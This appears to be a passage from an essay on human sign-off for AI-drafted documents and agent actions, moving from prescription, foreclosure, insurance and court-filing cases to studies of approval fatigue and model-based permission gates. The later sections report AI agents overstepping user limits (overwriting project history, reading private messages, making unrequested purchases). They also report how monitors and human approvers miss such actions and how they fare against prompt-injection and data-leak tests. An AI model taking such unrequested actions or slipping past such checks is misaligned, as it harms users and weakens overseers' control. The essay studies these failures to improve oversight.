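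Draft One's workflow does not make officers authenticate again when they sign, and it does not tie the signature to the exact text. A police department that copied the DEA's rules would get both safeguards, along with an on-screen statement of what signing means.

The limit on batches is also worth copying. A doctor may sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are all for the same patient and the doctor has marked each one separately. Prescribing for fifty patients therefore takes at least fifty authentications. This prevents one authentication from covering a whole day's prescriptions, though it doesn't make the doctor read them.

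### Where the prescription rules fall short

The required display describes the action but leaves out most of what a doctor needs to judge it, including the diagnosis and the patient's allergies and other medicines. A similar display for police would have the same gap if it showed the officer the report without the recording.

The rules also rely on the doctor's computer to display the same prescription it submits, so they don't meet the standard Breckenridge and colleagues set for a computer under an agent's control. A separate token still helps against a thief who has only the password.

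Two other measures help the doctor discover misuse afterwards. The software must give each prescriber a monthly log of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name, within seven days of the month's end, though the section that requires the log doesn't require anyone to read it. A doctor who discovers that a token is missing must report it within one business day, or may be held responsible for prescriptions written with it (Federal Register's *Requirements for Electronic Orders and Prescriptions* (2010)). A police department could add a monthly list of reports filed under each officer's name at little cost.

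These signing rules don't ensure good medical judgement. In November 2025, a federal jury convicted the founder and the clinical president of Done, an American telehealth company, of conspiring to distribute the stimulant Adderall. Prosecutors said that the company pushed clinicians to prescribe to people who didn't qualify and kept first appointments under 30 minutes. The case didn't depend on stolen credentials. Proof of which clinician signed a prescription helps investigators, but it doesn't protect patients when an employer pushes clinicians to prescribe more.

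### A signature with a stated meaning

Another part of the same title, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as a factory's record of how it made a batch of medicine. Under eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, any screen or printout of a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

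The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can cut it out, copy it or transfer it to falsify a record "by ordinary means" (CustomsMobile's *Signature/record linking*). This requirement is looser than the hash in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway. A database that ties each signature to one version of a record could presumably satisfy it, even if a skilled administrator could tamper with the database.

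Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024), requires weaker authentication than the prescription rules. It accepts a user name and a password as two components, although a user name is rarely secret, and one component is enough for further signatures in the same session. But an organisation must verify a person's identity before issuing a signature, and the audit trail must record who made each change without hiding the earlier entry.

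For an AI-prepared document, the signature's stated meaning is probably the most useful part. An officer who signs a burglary report as its author is claiming something different from an officer who signs as having reviewed it against the recording. In the first Maricopa County case, the court commissioner couldn't tell how much of the trooper's report AI had written. A label such as "reviewed against the recording" would at least have given the defence a specific statement to test. The sergeant's signature could have a different label.

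AI couldn't be one of the signers, because each signature under Part 11 must belong to one individual. Draft One would need two changes to meet these requirements. When a department uses another company's records system, the acknowledgement would have to appear in the filed report as well as in Axon's log, and the system would have to keep the officer's edits.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval

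Utah is testing prescription renewals without a doctor's signature. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The AI checks a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then recommends renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

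Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, signed in October 2025, removes the doctor's prior approval in stages (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Nolla Health started a similar pilot in September 2026 for first prescriptions of acne creams and other topical treatments. The table compares the two pilots, with details of Nolla's from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

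| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A physician approves each renewal in advance for the first 250 patients | A physician approves each prescription in advance for up to 100 patients |
| 2 | The AI renews for the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review every decision afterwards | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily |
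| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

Utah has therefore authorised AI prescriptions that no doctor approves in advance, but as of October neither company appeared to have reached that stage. Doctronic was still in stage 1 seven months into its pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fierce Healthcare also reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in stage 2, much less than the contract requires. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

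The pilot excludes controlled substances, so the DEA's signing rules don't apply to it, but other federal law might. State officials can waive only state requirements, and it is unclear whether these systems are medical devices that need the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

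### Did the doctors' review matter?

The first five months of results give some idea of what the doctors' approval added. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Out of every 100 renewals it recommended, the first doctor agreed with 91 and wanted more information on the other nine. A second doctor reviewed those nine and considered about six of them appropriate, which left about three in doubt.

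The doctors didn't approve everything, but the figures don't show how many bad renewals both of them missed. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Some of the nine objections were probably mistaken refusals, in the earlier formula's terms. The three in doubt are a better guide to what would change in stage 2, when patients would get the medicine before a doctor looked at the case.

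In an April letter signed by 11 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or stayed too long on an outdated treatment. State officials refused, noting in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair reason not to stop stage 1, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later stages.

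Doctronic's better argument rests on the claim in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be a more thorough check than the signature they replace. Testing this would require comparing the AI with ordinary renewals, but the published results compare it only with Doctronic's own reviewers.

In the contract, Utah's licensing division promises not to act against a "named prescriber", a provider whose only role is to have their name on a renewal that the AI decided. A pharmacist or patient who sees a doctor's name would normally assume that the doctor made the decision, so the contract also requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that the renewal came from AI. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, finds the company's accountability for injuries unclear,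 according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also said that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system.

### Ten thousand foreclosure documents a month

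In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. Around 2010, lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swore that they knew the facts of the loan.

Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That allows about one minute for each in a 170-hour working month. He didn't read everything he signed or check the attached exhibits, and he didn't sign in front of the notary who certified that he had. Similar practices at other large lenders became known as "robo-signing".

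Notarization is an old form of authentication in which an independent person checks the signer's identity and watches them sign. GMAC's process skipped that step, but nobody disputed that Stephan had signed. Homeowners' lawyers objected that he had sworn to personal knowledge he didn't have.

GMAC called the defects procedural and said the facts in its affidavits were accurate. It may have been right about most of them, since many of these borrowers had stopped paying. But an affidavit is supposed to let a judge rely on somebody who has looked at the records. When the signer hasn't looked, the judge can't tell an accurate affidavit from one with the wrong balance or lender.

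Forgeries also occurred in the same period. At DocX, which prepared mortgage documents, several employees signed the name "Linda Green", and the company's founder later went to prison. A passkey for each signer would have made that scheme much harder, but it would not have stopped Stephan, who would have approved the same 10,000 documents a month with his fingerprint.

The main remedy was a $25 billion settlement in 2012 between the five largest mortgage servicers, the federal government and 49 states. It required people to review the underlying records before signing affidavits. It also banned pay incentives that rewarded speed over care, and an independent monitor tested the companies' compliance. These terms changed the conditions under which people signed, which a better method of signing would not have done.

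### Insurance denials in bulk

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna reviewed claims with software that compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could deny it on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

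Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine, fairly cheap procedures, doesn't use AI, and reviews claims only after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. The patient can still be billed, though.

A stronger defence of the 1.2-second reviews is that if a policy excludes a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to think about, and a longer review would waste money. But then the software makes the decision, and the doctor's name adds only the appearance of medical judgement. An insurer could instead tell patients that a rule produced the denial and give them an easy way to reach a doctor who would read the file.

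The remedies so far are partial. Patients can appeal, but most people who receive a small bill probably won't. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action against Cigna to proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI from denying care as medically unnecessary and gives the decision to a licensed clinician who is competent in the issue. The law also requires AI tools to take account of the patient's medical history. It sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so an insurer could formally comply while its doctors still approved the software's suggestions too quickly.

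The DEA's limit on batches would have stopped doctors from denying fifty claims at once, because they would have had to authenticate separately for each patient. They might then have spent ten seconds on each claim instead of one, mostly on authenticating.

### Invented cases in court filings

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a person without one, to sign every filing. By presenting the document, the signer certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. This signature comes with an explicit duty to check, unlike a typed name on a police report, and a judge can penalize a signer who ignores that duty.

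An electronic court filing counts as signed by a lawyer if it is made through the lawyer's own account, with their authorisation and their name on the signature block. The federal courts began adding MFA to these accounts in 2025. MFA protects against an intruder filing under a lawyer's name, but not against invented citations, because the real account holder usually files those.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief without checking the cases. Schwartz said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases, and LoDuca said he had relied on Schwartz, whom he had known for decades. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'"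 and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

LoDuca was in a similar position to a sergeant who approves an officer's AI-drafted report. Each person assumed that someone before them had checked the text, and the person who signed it knew the least about how it was written.

By November 2026, courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The count comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, not lawyers.

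The database tracks court decisions (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), so it omits filings in which nobody noticed the problem and those that a party withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Counts also depend on how a case is defined. A tracker for the United Kingdom reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

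These totals show that a signature with a legal duty behind it doesn't reliably make people check. We can't calculate how often it fails, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI's help. That number has probably grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The error rate could therefore be falling while the number of bad filings rises.

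In one of the English cases, an investigating police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, though it left the offender's four-year sentence in place. The officer lost frontline duties. As with the trooper's report in Arizona, a signature on such a statement wouldn't show who chose the words.

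Courts have responded with fines, public criticism and, in some courtrooms, a requirement to certify that a person has checked any AI-written text. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes this tougher approach. Certification may alert lawyers who didn't know about the problem, but those who sign documents without reading them can sign the certificate without checking the text.

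Automatic checking is more promising. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. A court could run such a check on every filing and return those with citations it couldn't find. This would catch invented cases however careless the signer was, but not real cases that the lawyer had misunderstood or arguments that subtly harm the client.

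### Which remedies reached the problem?

The table sets out what each signature established and how regulators, courts or companies dealt with what it missed.

| Signed document | What the signature proved | What it didn't secure | Later remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled-drug prescription | Which prescriber's credential authorised which prescription, if the computer was honest | A sound medical decision | Prosecution, as in the Done case |
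| FDA-regulated record | Who signed, when and in what role | That the signer did the work the label describes | The audit trail and inspections can expose false entries |
| Foreclosure affidavit | That the named employee had signed | Personal knowledge of the loan | Required review of records, no incentives for haste, and outside testing |
| Bulk insurance denial | That a doctor had submitted it | A doctor's reading of the case | Partial: appeals, litigation and a California law |
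| Court filing | Whose account filed it | That the cited cases exist | Penalties, certificates and citation-checking tools |

The most useful remedies either reduced the pressure to sign quickly or had someone compare the document with the evidence behind it. The remedies didn't include stronger authentication, because outsiders already knew or could find out who had signed.

Opposing lawyers already do some of this comparison for court filings, since they have a reason to look up every citation and can do so in minutes. A burglary report seldom gets such a reader, because most defendants plead guilty. A police department would have to create the check itself, for example by having someone outside the officer's unit compare a random 5% of signed reports with the recordings. For an officer who signs 300 reports a year, that would be about 15 reports. If one in ten of that officer's reports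 contained a serious error that the recording could reveal, and the checker never missed one, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. The department would probably learn that the officer was signing too quickly, but most of the faulty reports would remain in the files.

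## Do the people who approve actually check?

When approval requests are frequent and look alike, most people don't check them well. The best measurements come from programmers who use coding agents, because some answer dozens of requests a day and the software records every answer.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

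A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect approver accepts 98% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, so they are willing to refuse when they have read something and have an opinion about it. Some of those rejections are probably about the users' preferences rather than danger.

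Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Experience pushes people in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually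 restore to an earlier version. It wouldn't suit a police report, because an officer who interrupts after the agent has filed it is too late.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, and a product that turns them into a standing permission may make that habit permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the request displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

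### Can people spot a bad request?

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with automatic checks. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users caught twice as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly three-quarters of them.

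In the earlier cost calculation, the gate broke even when the approver refused about 5% of wrong actions. An approver who refuses 17% of them is well above this threshold, but one who has already answered 50 requests is roughly at it.

Less obvious errors are hard to catch even when people have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement. The researchers had warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 39% of these defects (28 of 71). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

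Skill in the underlying task seemed to help. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A department choosing approvers should therefore probably favor knowledge of the subject over familiarity with the software.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action allowed the overreaching ones 40% of the time.

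Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding the phone call, the figure is 32%. Other approvals are harder to defend. In a group that set its own rules, participants approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

People may do better when they can use knowledge the agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of agents. The scientist detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that some of the agents introduced. But the agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the scientist noticed results that made no physical sense. Similarly, software can check the spelling of a street name in an officer's burglary report,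 but only someone who was at the house can say that the back door was already open.

### Older evidence

Psychologists found the same weakness in simulated cockpits. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to respond to, while people with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events it missed. This weakness is called automation bias, and expertise reduces it but doesn't remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

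Repetition and rarity can each make people miss what they should notice. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had seen the same dialog box many times were a third as likely to respond when its text changed. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

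When an agent makes fewer mistakes, its approver will probably catch a smaller share of them. The earlier calculation treats the agent's error rate and the approver's catch rate as independent, but improving the agent may lower both.

People do heed some warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Google Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections but fewer than a quarter of those about malicious software or phishing. People are more likely to heed a warning that is usually right than one that appears whenever a website has a minor fault.

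Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people also get worse at overseeing agents over time, because those who hand over a task get less practice at it and then lack the skill to judge the result. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's responses to train later agents, in which case careless approvals could reinforce bad behaviour. Their paper is an argument based on research in related fields, and doesn't measure how approvers change over months or years.

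### What repeated login prompts did to people

Approval fatigue was a problem for login systems before it was one for AI agents. As a second factor, many companies sent employees a phone request that they could accept with one tap. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and the contractor got a new request each time. According to Uber, the contractor eventually accepted one. Microsoft reported the same year that about 1% of users accept the first such request they get, so some people approve out of habit even without repeated requests.

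With number matching, the user approves a login by typing a short number from the login screen into the phone app, instead of just tapping once. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve it by reflex. Microsoft made this compulsory for phone approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. The US agency CISA recommends it as a stopgap for organisations that can't yet use methods such as passkeys, because an attacker can still trick someone into entering the number for the attacker's login.

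The case for number matching rests mainly on this reasoning, since there seem to be few published measurements of how much it reduced mistaken approvals. Number matching solves only part of the problem for agents, because an officer who expects a request to file the burglary report can copy "47" from the computer to the phone without reading the report.

### Can a rule on oversight make things worse?

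Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, and that an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the employee who checks it. Elish had already described how that employee takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green adds that the promise of oversight helps get the system adopted.

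If an organisation would use the system with or without a check, a weak check is better than none, since refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands is better than refusing none of them. But a police department might never have bought software to draft its reports if it couldn't promise that an officer would review every one. The right comparison would then be with reports that officers wrote themselves.

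The best defense of a legal requirement for human approval is that it gives people something to enforce. In the SCHUFA case, for example, a bank employee's involvement didn't settle whether the decision was automated. A regulator could go further and demand evidence of how many errors the approvers catch.

This is close to Green's own proposal, which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the planned oversight works, with public review before adoption. Green's objection is strong against rules that only require a human to be present and much weaker against rules that require a measured catch rate, but few existing rules require one.

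### Do the proposed remedies work?

The most popular remedy is to send fewer requests. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports it, but that comparison wasn't randomised, and testers who had answered many requests may have been tired or may have clicked faster from the start. In one group of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically, so participants saw 10 requests instead of 18. They approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who saw every request. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so cutting hundreds of requests might still help.

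Yan also let 35 people write standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the average number of requests to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then said yes to 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment couldn't test this. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

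Showing the evidence behind an agent's work can make review faster without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to text and screenshots from the agent's work. Twelve employees of a technology company used it to judge whether an agent's answers were right. They found errors about 40 seconds sooner than with an ordinary record of the agent's steps, but their overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new screen (4.8 out of 7) than with the ordinary record (3.6).

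One reason may be that the screen repeated the agent's own judgements. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the screen displayed a green tick. The earlier test of approval cards found a large benefit from showing the real action, but its approvers were AI models. There appears to be no similar test on people, and no test of whether marking the changes between two drafts helps an approver. Marking changes could distract an approver from an error that was in both drafts. For a burglary report, the safest evidence is the recording itself, because the agent hasn't selected it.

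Some indirect evidence supports making the approver enter a fact. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the software made them do something first, such as commit to their own answer. People disliked these designs, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on people who approve agents' actions. The choice of fact would matter, because an officer can copy a report number without thinking but would have to remember the scene to enter how many people were in the house.

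Planted errors are a good way to measure whether approvers are paying attention. Anthropic's experiment used one large planted error, a dangerous command that never ran even if the tester approved it.

It is less clear that planted errors teach people to be careful. In a 2025 study, Grant Ho and colleagues sent fake phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Training the people who fell for them improved results by only 1.7% on average. Dissanayake and colleagues found a possible short-term effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the study found no overall difference in how often participants caught defects before and after a visible failure.

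A minimum reading time may help a little. In the dialog-box study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, more people noticed the changed text when they had to wait before closing the box. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. However, some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, and people can look at something else during a compulsory wait. A limit on approvals per shift would at least have prevented the bulk signing of foreclosure affidavits. Nobody appears to have tested whether a break restores an approver's attention to agents' requests.

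A second reviewer adds less than one might expect. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone. Anthropic's figures show a similar problem when a person and an automatic check review the same commands. The automatic check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, when they should have refused about 16 if the two made their mistakes independently. Adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

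Those testers were also answering many routine requests, so a reviewer who saw only doubtful cases might do better. The second reviewer should also decide before seeing the first one's answer, and ideally use different evidence. For example, a sergeant reviewing a report adds more by listening to the recording than by rereading the report.

There is no direct evidence that auditing a sample of approvals makes the people who approve agents' decisions more careful. The closest evidence comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found in 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. This suggests that audits work best when approvers expect them and are graded on errors, not speed.

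### When a model approves instead

Some developers have concluded that a model should approve routine actions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It is now the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit them within the project without approval. Most other actions go to a separate model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The model flags doubtful actions in a quick first pass, then reasons about them in a slower second pass. If it refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions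 again.

Anthropic published the first three error rates below when it introduced the feature. The last comes from the experiment with the testers.

| Actions tested | Number | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic employees' real actions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
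| The dangerous commands that testers saw | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |

The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from real mistakes by agents, although it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's history.

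The error rate also depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of Anthropic's system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where it reportedly missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's request. Anthropic has since changed the system.

Evidence from real use favours auto mode but isn't conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

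Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded in auto mode, in tests it commissioned from an outside company. The programmer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence of how well the approving model works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without the approving model.

A model can also check things no person would have time for. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives the approving model a short report of what happened. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state.

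Harm occurred in 6.7% of Caper's test tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode. When the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the command used, the rate was 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. This approach suits commands whose effects stay inside the copy, but it can't show effects outside it, such as what a prosecutor will do after receiving a police report.

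None of these systems provides an accountable person. If a model approved the burglary report, the audit trail could show which model allowed it and under what settings, but nobody could testify that the report was true. The user who accepted the default, the administrator who permitted it and the company that built the system all made choices about the system, but none of them looked at this report. California's law would still require the officer's signature. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision made by one model and approved by a second would presumably still be based solely on automated processing.

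Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a full substitute for human approval either, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A police department could divide approvals the same way, with a model approving record lookups and an officer approving the filing of a report. The model could also check the draft report against the recording and list possible errors for the officer. But the officer may take an empty list as proof that the draft is sound. To find out whether the officer still reads the report, the department would need to plant errors that the model doesn't flag.
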